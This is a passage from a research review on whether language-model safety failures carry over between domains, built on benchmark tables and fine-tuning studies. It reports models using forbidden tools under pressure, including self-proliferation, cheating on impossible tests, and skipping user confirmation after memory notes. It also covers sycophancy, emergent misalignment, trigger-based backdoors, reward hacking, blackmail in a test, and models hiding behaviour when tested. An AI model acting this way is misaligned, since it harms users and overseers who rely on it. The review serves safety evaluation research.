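| Environmental crime | 0 | 27 | 32 | 37 | 28 | 24.7 |
| Election manipulation | 3 | 22 | 17 | 35 | 48 | 25.0 |
| Labour exploitation | 20 | 50 | 57 | 50 | 72 | 49.7 |
| Scientific fraud | 25 | 67 | 93 | 75 | 88 | 69.7 |
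| Surveillance | 52 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 100 | 85.7 |

Testing Llama 3.3 only on environmental crime would have revealed no failures in 60 responses, but the model helped with about half of the surveillance requests. The models could usually identify the surveillance as harmful. In 79% of model-scenario pairs for surveillance, the model clearly identified the harm in one version of the scenario and gave substantial help in the other, compared with 4% for trafficking.

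Rates also varied widely within each domain. The models never helped to exploit migrant workers, but they complied with 84.4% of requests to monitor employees, which Bugaud also counted as labour exploitation. They complied with 46.7% of requests about trafficking in supply chains and 36.7% of requests about grant fraud, although scientific fraud had a much higher rate overall. Each of these sub-topics seems to cover only a few scenarios, so the exact figures are uncertain.

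Bugaud split the variation among the 700 combinations of model and scenario into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between domains | 35.6% |
| Differences between scenarios in the same domain | 26.3% |
| Differences between models | 14.6% |
| Remainder | 23.5% |

The remainder is whatever the average permissiveness of each scenario and each model doesn't explain. Some of it is true interaction, such as a model that is usually cautious but permissive about one kind of fraud. The rest is chance. Bugaud ran each prompt three times but didn't use the differences between runs to separate interaction from chance.

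If model and domain interact, each model has its own weak domains, which matters for transfer. In a rough check using the table of failure rates, domain accounts for about 71% of the variation among the 35 entries, model for 22%, and particular combinations of the two for only 7%. These five models therefore have largely the same weak domains. Most of the 23.5% remainder probably comes from chance and from differences between individual scenarios, which average out within a domain.

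It is less clear that the domain itself causes the differences. Bugaud wrote only one request for help per scenario, and the phrasing differed systematically between domains. Engineering terms such as "design" and "architecture" appeared in 47% of the requests. The surveillance and scientific fraud prompts were especially likely to combine such terms with a claimed official role, while prompts in the four least permissive domains mostly named the harm in plain criminal terms. Framing may therefore explain some of the 71-point gap between trafficking and surveillance. A researcher could measure its effect by rewriting the trafficking requests as engineering tasks and describing the surveillance requests as crimes. Bugaud suggests a similar experiment but hasn't run it.

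Failure rates also tend to be lower in domains that US law covers more fully. The four domains with the lowest rates all have dedicated criminal statutes and enforcement agencies. Labour exploitation is partly covered, while scientific fraud and surveillance have neither. The same pattern appears within labour exploitation, where federal trafficking law applies to the exploitation of migrants but employee monitoring is largely unregulated. Bugaud treats this as a correlation with several possible explanations, including how often each harm appears in training data.

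Bugaud describes the legal pattern as something noticed afterwards, but also says the seven domains were chosen in advance to differ in legal codification. If they were, the 71-point gap shows how far apart two domains can be, and a typical pair is probably closer. The four domains with strong criminal laws were within about 10 points of each other.

The size of the gaps also depends on how strictly failure is defined. When Bugaud counted only scores of at least 4 as failures, the failure rate was still 56.7% for surveillance, but it fell to 21.7% for scientific fraud and 5.7% for labour exploitation, below election manipulation at 9.3%. A second judge model agreed closely with the first on a sample of 140 responses. No human checked either judge, and Gemma 3 graded its own responses as well as other models'.

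Failure rates also varied in PropensityBench, where the domains had more in common. Sehwag and colleagues built all 979 scenarios around the same choice between a safe tool that keeps failing and a forbidden one that works. The scenarios cover biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or acquiring resources without permission. Each scenario ran under six kinds of pressure, for 5,874 tasks in total. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model used the forbidden tool at any point:

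| Model | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity | Self-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 21.2 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 4.3 | 10.3 | 31.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.6 | 16.2 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 12.9 | 27.7 | 51.1 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.0 | 57.1 | 61.5 | 56.3 |
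| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 70.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.6 | 70.7 | 78.7 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0 | 63.8 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.7 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5 | 74.1 | 86.0 | 90.5 |
| Average | 34.1 | 43.5 | 55.5 | 52.8 |

Every model failed least often in biosecurity. o4-mini failed seven times as often in cybersecurity as in biosecurity, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed almost six times as often in self-proliferation as in biosecurity. Testing only biosecurity would have made both models look safer than they were. Gemini 2.0 Flash's failure rate was similar in all four domains, but it was above 70% in each.

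Disagreement about the right choice is unlikely to explain these differences. Sehwag and colleagues chose domains with clear ethical boundaries and always explained in the instructions what harm the forbidden tool would do. Failure rates can therefore differ between domains even when the right choice is clear in all of them.

### Model rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the models' ranking in one domain matches their ranking in another. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Bugaud calculated it for all 21 pairs of domains, and every value was positive, with an average of 0.68. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, and all 21 were independent, the chance of all being positive would be less than 1 in 2 million.

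The correlations aren't independent, however, because they all come from the same seven rankings. If the order in corruption resembles the orders in trafficking and elections, the last two will usually resemble each other. Friedman's test avoids the problem by counting each domain as one ranking of the five models. For Bugaud's failure rates, it gives a probability of only about 1 in 2,500 that agreement at least this strong would arise by chance.

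Much of the correlation between domains comes from Llama 3.3, which had the lowest failure rate in all seven. Without it, the average correlation falls to about 0.35, and four of the 21 correlations become negative. Gemma 3 was the second safest of the five models on corruption and elections but the worst on scientific fraud. A buyer could have correctly concluded from any one domain that Llama 3.3 was the most cautious model, but would have learned much less about how the other four ranked.

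The rankings in PropensityBench are steadier. The correlations between its domains, calculated from the table above, range from 0.88 to 0.99. Failure rates in biosecurity alone range from under 5% to over 70%, so most of the models are too far apart to change places. Despite the high correlations, the safest model differed by domain. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest failure rate in biosecurity and chemical security, while o3 had the lowest in the other two domains. In self-proliferation, Claude Sonnet 4 failed more than twice as often as o3.

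Better-behaved models are harder to rank at all. Bugaud repeated the experiment with five closed models and got these failure rates, in percent:

| Domain | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific fraud | 35.0 | 40.4 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Surveillance | 35.0 | 3.8 | 0 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Labour exploitation | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
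| Environmental crime | 0 | 18.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corruption, elections and trafficking (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 35 combinations of model and domain, 25 have a failure rate of zero. Scientific fraud and surveillance again have the highest average failure rates, which supports the idea that models from different companies share weak spots. But all five models tie on corruption, elections and trafficking, so results there can't be used to predict which model will fail elsewhere. For example, GPT-4.1 has a failure rate of 35% on surveillance, while GPT-5.2 has a rate of 3.8%.

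Each figure is based on at most 60 responses, so a measured failure rate of zero could still mean a true rate of about 5%. The 18.5% for GPT-5.2 on environmental crime is also very uncertain (confidence interval 0% to 44.4%) because content filters blocked many of its prompts.

Bugaud accessed these models through the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with its own instructions and filters. Bugaud argues that these safeguards can only lower the failure rates, so the underlying models would probably comply at least as often. The safeguards could also affect some domains more than others. A coding assistant might refuse a request about elections as off-topic but treat a request to build a surveillance system as ordinary programming, which would exaggerate the differences between domains.

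A model's rank on one test is a much less reliable guide to its rank on a second test when the two measure different kinds of failure. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine areas, including privacy, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and over-refusal. GPT-4o had the highest privacy score, 91.1 out of 100, but scored only 51.4 for resisting jailbreaks. Qwen3.5-27B scored 48.4 for privacy and 99.5 for resisting jailbreaks. Across all the models, the correlations between privacy and the other areas averaged only 0.13 in absolute value. Models that resisted jailbreaks well also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

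Deniz and colleagues then ranked the top 15 models with six sets of weights, each reflecting the priorities of a different kind of user, such as a hospital or a software company. Switching between sets changed the order of 27% of model pairs on average, and GPT-4o's position varied by 13 places.

An experiment on AI agents' memory also shows that a ranking can carry over to a new subject but not to a new kind of failure. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a later session, the agent received a high-stakes task in which the files contained a good reason to check with the user first. Half of these tasks involved coding, and half came from everyday life, including housing,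 finance and immigration. The table shows how often the agents went ahead without asking, in percent:

| Model | Everyday life, no note | Everyday life, with note | Coding, no note | Coding, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 79.0 | 0.6 | 81.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 57.6 | 0.4 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9 | 39.1 | 5.5 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 16.1 | 1.3 | 15.2 |
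| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

With notes, the five models rank in the same order in both domains, and their failure rates are close. Liang and colleagues also tested for cheating. The agents first repaired outdated software tests and wrote notes about how they did it. They then attempted programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the stated requirements, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The notes raised Sonnet 4.6's cheating rate by 4 percentage points, although it had been the worst of the five models at checking with users. Opus 4.8 had been the second best, but its cheating rate rose by 45 points, from 29% to 74%.

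The notes in the two experiments differed in content, so the change in ranking may partly reflect how each model responds to a particular kind of note. Fable 5 did well in both experiments but had a different weakness. After users had complained about feedback that missed their mistakes, its notes led it to claim to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes.

There is therefore good evidence that model rankings hold across subjects when the tests share a design and the models differ widely, as in PropensityBench. The evidence is weaker for the middle of Bugaud's ranking, and weaker still when comparing different kinds of failure, such as privacy leaks with jailbreaks, or acting without permission with cheating.

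### Stressor patterns

PropensityBench has the most data on stressors. Its six kinds of pressure are tight deadlines, financial losses, offers of greater power, shortages of resources, threats to the model's own survival and assurances that nobody is monitoring it. Each task adds up to 12 messages of increasing force, all of one kind. The table gives failure rates in percent for six of the 12 models, averaged over the four domains:

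| Model | Time | Money | Power | Resources | Survival | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 44.4 | 52.6 | 40.9 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.1 | 61.7 | 49.5 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.1 | 73.2 | 58.1 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
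| Average of all 12 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 48.2 |

On average, all six kinds of pressure seem about equally effective, but individual models differ in which ones affect them most. GPT-4o failed most often when told that oversight was weak, but this was the least effective pressure on o3. Threats to the model's survival had the least effect on GPT-4o but were among the more effective pressures on Llama 3.1 70B.

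Sehwag and colleagues report that the effects of the six pressures are remarkably consistent across the four domains. However, their comparison combines all 12 models, so it could miss opposite changes in individual models, such as one becoming more sensitive to deadlines in cybersecurity while another becomes less so. The tables break down each model's results by domain and by pressure separately, so they don't show whether the pressures that affect a model most in one domain also affect it most in the others.

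The design may also make the six pressures look more alike than they are. Under every pressure, the safe tool keeps failing and the messages come from increasingly senior people. On average, 35% of a model's failures came before the first pressure message, when the kind of pressure couldn't have made a difference. These early failures made up 76% of the total for Qwen 3 8B, whose failure rates under the six pressures were within about 4 points of each other, and 8.5% for GPT-4o, whose rates were up to 19.5 points apart.

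It is also hard to say how much of the increase in failures comes from the pressure itself. The average failure rate rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% by the end of a full run with pressure. But a run without pressure gave the model 12 turns to use the forbidden tool, while a full run could last 156 turns. Some models might eventually have used the tool after enough errors, even without threats or deadlines. A control group that received neutral reminders would show how many models do so without pressure.

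Clearer evidence comes from the renaming experiment, in which o4-mini's overall failure rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, because it has results for each model in each domain. The increases by domain, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity | Self-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 32.2 | 50.2 | 41.1 | 50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.5 | 40.9 | 30.2 | 38.9 |
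| OpenAI o3 | 20.2 | 35.0 | 35.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 25.4 | 28.7 | 25.2 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

Across all 12 models and four domains, the failure rate rose in 47 of 48 model-domain pairs. o4-mini had the largest increase in every domain, and Claude Sonnet 4 was always second or third. A developer who found this weakness in one domain would have been right to expect it in the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's small increases are less reassuring because it already used the forbidden tool in most tasks, so its failure rate had little room to rise.

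Instructions to be warm and supportive also had similar effects across related topics. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) wrote 80 messages from imaginary users about stress at work or school, eating and body image, loneliness, and substance use. Each user described an unhealthy habit and wanted the model to approve of it or help with it. Six models answered with no special instructions, with an instruction to be supportive, and with an instruction to validate the user's feelings strongly.

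The supportive instruction did not significantly change safety, but strong validation reduced the average safety score from about 1.4 to 1.0 out of 2. Scores fell in all four topics, most sharply for loneliness and substance use. When one user wanted encouragement to keep up a streak of days without speaking to anyone, several models praised the user's strength or independence.

The overall drop came from Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat-V3 and Qwen3-Next-80B, whose scores fell in most topics. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2, stayed safe in nearly all of them. For these six models, a test on one topic would usually have shown whether strong validation was a problem on the others. But all the topics concern personal wellbeing, and Lalwani and Salam used only one wording of each instruction, so the result may not extend to other domains or other ways of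 asking for warmth.

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested appeals to authority on a wider range of subjects, although the failures it measured are wrong answers rather than harmful actions. It took 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 academic subjects, added a false claim from a supposed expert, such as a physician confident that option B was correct, and measured how often 22 models chose the expert's wrong answer. GPT-4 did so 80% of the time overall, ranging from 43% in elementary mathematics to 98% in general knowledge. GPT-5 did so 3.6% of the time overall, ranging from 0% to 9%, with the same two subjects at the extremes.

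Celebi and colleagues suggest that stronger models' resistance to pressure generalises across subjects, based on their less variable failure rates, but rates that stay near zero can't vary much. GPT-5 chose the expert's wrong answer 47 times, but in 35 of those cases it had already given the same answer without pressure. The differences between subjects may therefore mostly reflect which questions are hard for GPT-5. GPT-4 switched to the expert's answer on 920 questions, so its results are much better evidence that one stressor can work across many subjects, though more strongly in some than in others.

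In *aiXamine*, a model's best and worst categories within a typical jailbreak test were 47 points apart on average, and Deniz and colleagues conclude that safety behaviour fails to generalise. But the categories appear to be mainly styles of attack, so the gap suggests that a model can resist one style and give in to another. Each style could still work equally well in every domain.

In the tests of how models handle harmful content, the average gap was only 16.8 points, and much of it could be chance. If a test had ten categories of 50 prompts each and a model's true score was 80% in all of them, the best and worst categories would still be about 17 points apart on average.

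An experiment can show that a pattern of stressors carries over from one domain to another only if it tests at least two stressors in at least two domains and reports results separately for each model. Liang and colleagues' work on memory meets this standard on a small scale. Besides the notes about skipping confirmation, they tested notes that agents wrote after a user asked them to prioritise speed. They compared the two kinds of note in coding and in everyday life, first on tasks where the agent should have asked the user and then on tasks where it should have run a check itself.

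For Opus 4.7, the notes about confirmation led to more failures than the notes about speed in all four comparisons. For Sonnet 4.6, they did so in three. The exception was coding tasks where the agent should have run its own check, which it failed 72% of the time with the notes about speed and 66% with the notes about confirmation. On tasks where the agent should have asked the user, the notes about confirmation led to more failures for both models, in both coding and everyday life. This directly supports the idea that a vulnerability profile can carry over between domains, but it covers only two stressors and two models from one company. Fable 5 failed only about 5% of the time in each domain with the notes about confirmation, so it would take a much larger experiment to tell whether it has a stable profile.

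## Why would a weakness carry over between domains, and can that be predicted?

A model that gives reckless medical advice may also give reckless advice about home repairs. This could happen because training gives a model a broad disposition, such as indifference to the user's safety, which affects its answers on every subject. Alternatively, training may give it many local habits, each learned from particular examples. A model trained on thousands of refusals of requests about weapons, but hardly any refusals of requests to spy on employees, may then be careful about weapons and careless about spying.

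If a single disposition drives a model's behaviour in every domain, changing that behaviour in one domain should change it in all the others, even unrelated ones. If the model instead has separate dispositions for different kinds of domain, the change should spread only to domains that resemble the training examples, and a developer who fixes a weakness in one domain will have to fix it again in less similar ones. Differences between domains in ordinary models don't show which explanation is right, because a single disposition could still show more strongly in some domains than in others. A better test is to deliberately change a model's behaviour in one domain and check whether its behaviour changes in the others.

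### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues published the result that started this line of research. They took finished language models and trained them further (fine-tuning) on a small set of code examples with security holes. Afterwards the models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. Later that year, Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. Some researchers concluded that the models had taken on an evil persona, which is the most extreme version of the first picture.

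### A straight line between two domains

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far bad behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe answers to ordinary questions about either medicine or extreme sports. One example is advice to a novice skateboarder to start with large flights of stairs and leave off the protective gear. They then measured each model's failure rate on new questions from the training domain and from five others, including cooking, cybersecurity and DIY. In a second set of experiments, they did the same for sycophancy, training the models on legal or medical questions.

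The researchers repeated the training many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model. Some runs barely affected the model, while others made almost every answer unsafe. Each run gives one point on a graph, with the failure rate in the training domain on one axis and the failure rate in another domain on the other.

For most pairs of domains, the points fall near a straight line once a probit transform has stretched the two axes. Percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, so a graph of the raw rates tends to bend at the ends. The transform replaces each rate with a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 16% becomes −1 and 2.3% becomes −2. One way to understand this is to imagine that each response has a hidden degree of recklessness, and that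 the judge labels it unsafe above some threshold. Fine-tuning pushes the whole bell curve of responses towards the threshold, and the transformed rate shows how far it has moved. The line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{train}})$$

where p_train and p_other are the failure rates in the two domains, Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, α is the intercept and β is the slope. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, the two rates are always equal. With a slope of 0, nothing carries over.

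An invented pair of domains with an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.6 gives these predictions:

| Failure rate in the training domain | After the transform | Times 0.6, minus 0.5 | Predicted rate in the other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.27 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.27 | 61% |

The gap between the domains depends on how badly the model behaves. If a model misbehaved 10% of the time in both domains and further training raised the rate in the first to 90%, the rate in the second would reach only 61%.

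In the 14 pairs of domains that Mukherjee and colleagues present as their main results, the line accounts for at least 90% of the variation in the other domain's transformed rates. More surprisingly, models from different companies lie close to the same line. A harder test is to fit the line to four of the models and use it to predict the fifth. The R² of these predictions is 1 if they are perfect, 0 if they are only as good as always guessing the fifth model's own average, and negative if they are worse than that.

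| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² with one model left out | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Median R² with a whole model family left out | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Tests with R² below 0 (one model left out) | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median size of the error in the failure rate (one model left out) | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

The sycophancy predictions have a much higher R² but are wrong by about the same number of points. R² measures the errors relative to how much the rates vary, so it can be high even when the errors are too large for some practical purposes.

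The clearest exception is OLMo-3-7B. When the researchers trained it on extreme sports and tested it on medicine, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. Its R² for cooking after training on sports was −6.81, although the typical error was 14.3 points, not much worse than usual. The R² was so low because the model's failure rate in cooking hardly varied, which left little variation for the line to explain.

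For sycophancy, the line was close to equality, meaning that sycophancy was about as strong in other domains as in the training domain. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy spreads more easily than unsafe advice. Similarities in the data may also have contributed. In the training examples they print for both subjects, a user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief, and the test questions come from the same collection. A model that had learned to agree with any message of that form would seem to generalise across subjects.

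The slope also depends on how the model learned the behaviour. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and fine-tuning normally adjusts all of them. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted only the first three layers, and 0.37 when they adjusted only the last three. They then paired runs of each kind whose failure rates in the training domain were within two points of each other. Among pairs that failed at least half the time there, the last-layer run typically had a failure rate 28 points lower in other domains. Two models can therefore be equally unsafe in medicine but very different in DIY. Common ways of restraining fine-tuning, such as penalising large changes to the model, had little effect on the slope.

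This fits poorly with the idea that a model has a single disposition that a test in any domain would reveal. It also makes the line less useful for evaluating a finished model, because the evaluator rarely knows how the model acquired its weaknesses.

### Distance from the training examples

Each pair of domains needs its own line, so the method can't predict behaviour in a domain where nobody has tested any model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a clue that is available before fine-tuning begins. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. Prompts that the model processes in similar ways produce lists that point in similar directions. If h is the list for a test prompt and c is the average list for the training prompts, the distance between them is

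$$d = 1 - \frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert}$$

This is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and data. A judge model then rated how evil their answers to 822 prompts from real users were, from 0 to 100. The further a prompt was from the training examples, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern wasn't simply due to the nearby prompts already inviting worse answers.

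The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the response to any single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also report the layer with the best result, though many other layers showed the same trend. In the three advice datasets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Nearby prompts didn't tend to be more open-ended for the insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the trend there.

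The form of the training examples mattered as well as their subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversations about programming. On average, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment in ordinary chat as the advice versions. A tester who chooses domains by subject alone could therefore miss a more important boundary, such as the one between answering questions and writing software.

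Li and colleagues also checked whether misalignment from different domains shares a common direction inside the model. Earlier researchers had subtracted a model's average activations on good responses from those on bad ones and treated the difference as a general direction of misalignment. In one Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

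This evidence favours local habits, though they are broader than the training subject. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the test prompts or added random text to them, simple distance no longer predicted how the misalignment changed, but a direction they fitted separately to each training dataset did. So a measure that works across subjects may not work across wordings of the same request.

### Character as a latent variable

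Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) defend a version of the broad disposition explanation in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They propose that fine-tuning can change a model's character, which then shapes its responses to all sorts of tasks. Character here is a latent variable, something that nobody observes directly but that would explain many observations at once, as general intelligence is supposed to explain why pupils who do well in one subject often do well in others.

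In one study, researchers had a model answer users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance in one of three characters: evil, sycophantic, or prone to confidently making things up. They then fine-tuned two models on answers from one domain and tested them on the others. Each trait appeared outside its training domain, although evil was weaker than the other two. Fine-tuning on answers that were merely incorrect produced almost no misalignment but lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. The evil answers left those scores almost unchanged, so the evil models hadn't simply become less competent.

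Su and colleagues found almost no misalignment after incorrect advice, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues' models spread bad advice widely. Much of this difference is probably due to how they defined failure. Su and colleagues counted a response as misaligned only if it showed a clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts. Mukherjee and colleagues counted any dangerous advice. When they relabelled about 547,000 of their responses on medicine and DIY using the stricter standard from the original work on emergent misalignment, the share labelled unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The straight-line pattern still held, but careless advice evidently spreads much more readily than malice.

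The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of character. Openly evil answers are more extreme than incorrect ones and might have had more effect for that reason alone. All the answers for a given trait also came from one fixed instruction, so they shared a manner that the models could copy on any subject. Perhaps a model learns what its examples have in common, so it learns something broader when they share an attitude than when they share little beyond a subject. That would reconcile most of these findings, but nobody has yet varied subject and attitude separately.

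A test can miss even a broad disposition. In another experiment, Su and colleagues began half the training prompts with a trigger, such as a rare word, and paired those prompts with malicious answers. The other half had no trigger and normal answers. The trained trait then appeared strongly when the trigger was present and stayed near its usual level otherwise. A tester who didn't know the trigger could test every domain without finding the trait.

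### What reinforcement learning favours

Few developers deliberately teach a model to give bad advice, so weaknesses in real products are more likely to arise as side effects of ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training strengthens whatever the model did in successful attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a toy model how a trait can spread without earning any reward itself. The trait becomes more common if it tends to occur with the rewarded behaviour, and rarer if it tends to occur with the opposite behaviour.

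Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments. For example, if a training run makes 1,000 attempts in one environment, a shortcut that works only there has 1,000 chances to earn reward. If the attempts are spread evenly over 50 environments, each local shortcut has only 20 chances, but a strategy that works everywhere still has 1,000. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to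 be for it to dominate.

If this is right, the trend towards training on many kinds of task should make broad dispositions more common, and results from one domain more informative about others. But a broad disposition may not produce similar failure rates across domains. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, earning high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model might rig a software test only where it expects no grader to notice. Its failure rate would then be low in domains with close checking and high in others, and its single disposition would look like separate habits specific to each domain.

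The evidence that reinforcement learning has this effect is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of one OpenAI model sided more with their grader's wishes as training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for traits such as truthfulness, and the model improved in domains they had kept out of training. This repeated an earlier result from OpenAI. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried, possibly because those models had less room to improve or needed better training data.

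Forecasts of what training will do to a particular behaviour look more promising. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures, before reinforcement learning starts, how common a behaviour is and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Using these measurements and a constant fitted to a single run, it predicted how much each kind of reward would rise, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. It also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink. The method forecasts changes over time, not from one domain to another, but a developer could take both measurements in every domain of interest.

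Tracing an existing weakness to its source is harder. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that became confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of training prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but leaving the prompts out altogether didn't, so the model could apparently learn the traits from the rest of the data too. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of that data produce the traits.

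### Whether a few situations can support a claim about many

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, doubt that current evidence can support any claim about how safe a model is in general. They mainly criticize tests in which a model reads a description of a situation and says what it would do. Its answer to a few sentences may differ from what it does as an agent with tools, a memory and a long stream of messy information. But they also make an argument that applies to almost every safety test.

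A claim that a model is safe covers the enormous range of situations where people might realistically use it and where it could do harm. A few tests can show that a car is safe to drive, because it will behave in much the same way on other roads. We can't assume this of an AI agent because its behaviour is far more complex, so a general claim about its safety needs evidence from a wide variety of situations. A handful of severe failures can also overturn a favourable verdict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that testers don't yet have enough evidence to generalise over more than a trivial number of situations.

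The fine-tuning experiments partly answer this question. Behaviour in one domain sometimes resembles behaviour in another closely enough to predict a new model's failure rate to within about 10 points. The resemblance weakens as the distance between the domains grows, and researchers can measure that distance in advance. They can therefore test whether a weakness carries over, one pair of domains at a time.

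But the lines come from models that researchers deliberately altered, and all the points on a line share one cause. If doctors gave volunteers different doses of a sedative, drowsiness and reaction times would probably increase together in a neat pattern. That pattern wouldn't let the doctors predict an unsedated person's reaction time from how sleepy the person felt, because people get sleepy for many other reasons. Deployed models likewise differ in their data, graders and safety training, any of which could affect one domain more than another.

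For ordinary models, failure rates in one domain may still predict those in another if the tests have the same design. In a rough calculation from PropensityBench's results for 12 models, a probit line based on biosecurity failure rates accounts for about 87% of the variation in cybersecurity failure rates. But the line predicts a cybersecurity failure rate of about 29% for OpenAI's o3, almost twice the actual 14.7%.

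A prediction with a 10-point error is tolerable when failure rates range from almost zero to 98%, but it wouldn't help a company choose between models that fail 0.1% and 2% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues used at most 256 questions in most domains, too few to measure rates that low. They also tested only single chat answers, without tools or stressors, so their results can't show whether a vulnerability profile carries over.

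Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest a use for altered models that avoids some of these problems. As a first check on a safety test, researchers would train models to have a known dangerous tendency and see whether the test detects it across different situations and kinds of agent. A test that missed the tendency would be of little use. The two authors also recommend including models whose bad tendencies arose naturally, and warn that the check could fail if a model recognises the test and hides the behaviour.

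## How can safety be measured where the safe choice is unclear?

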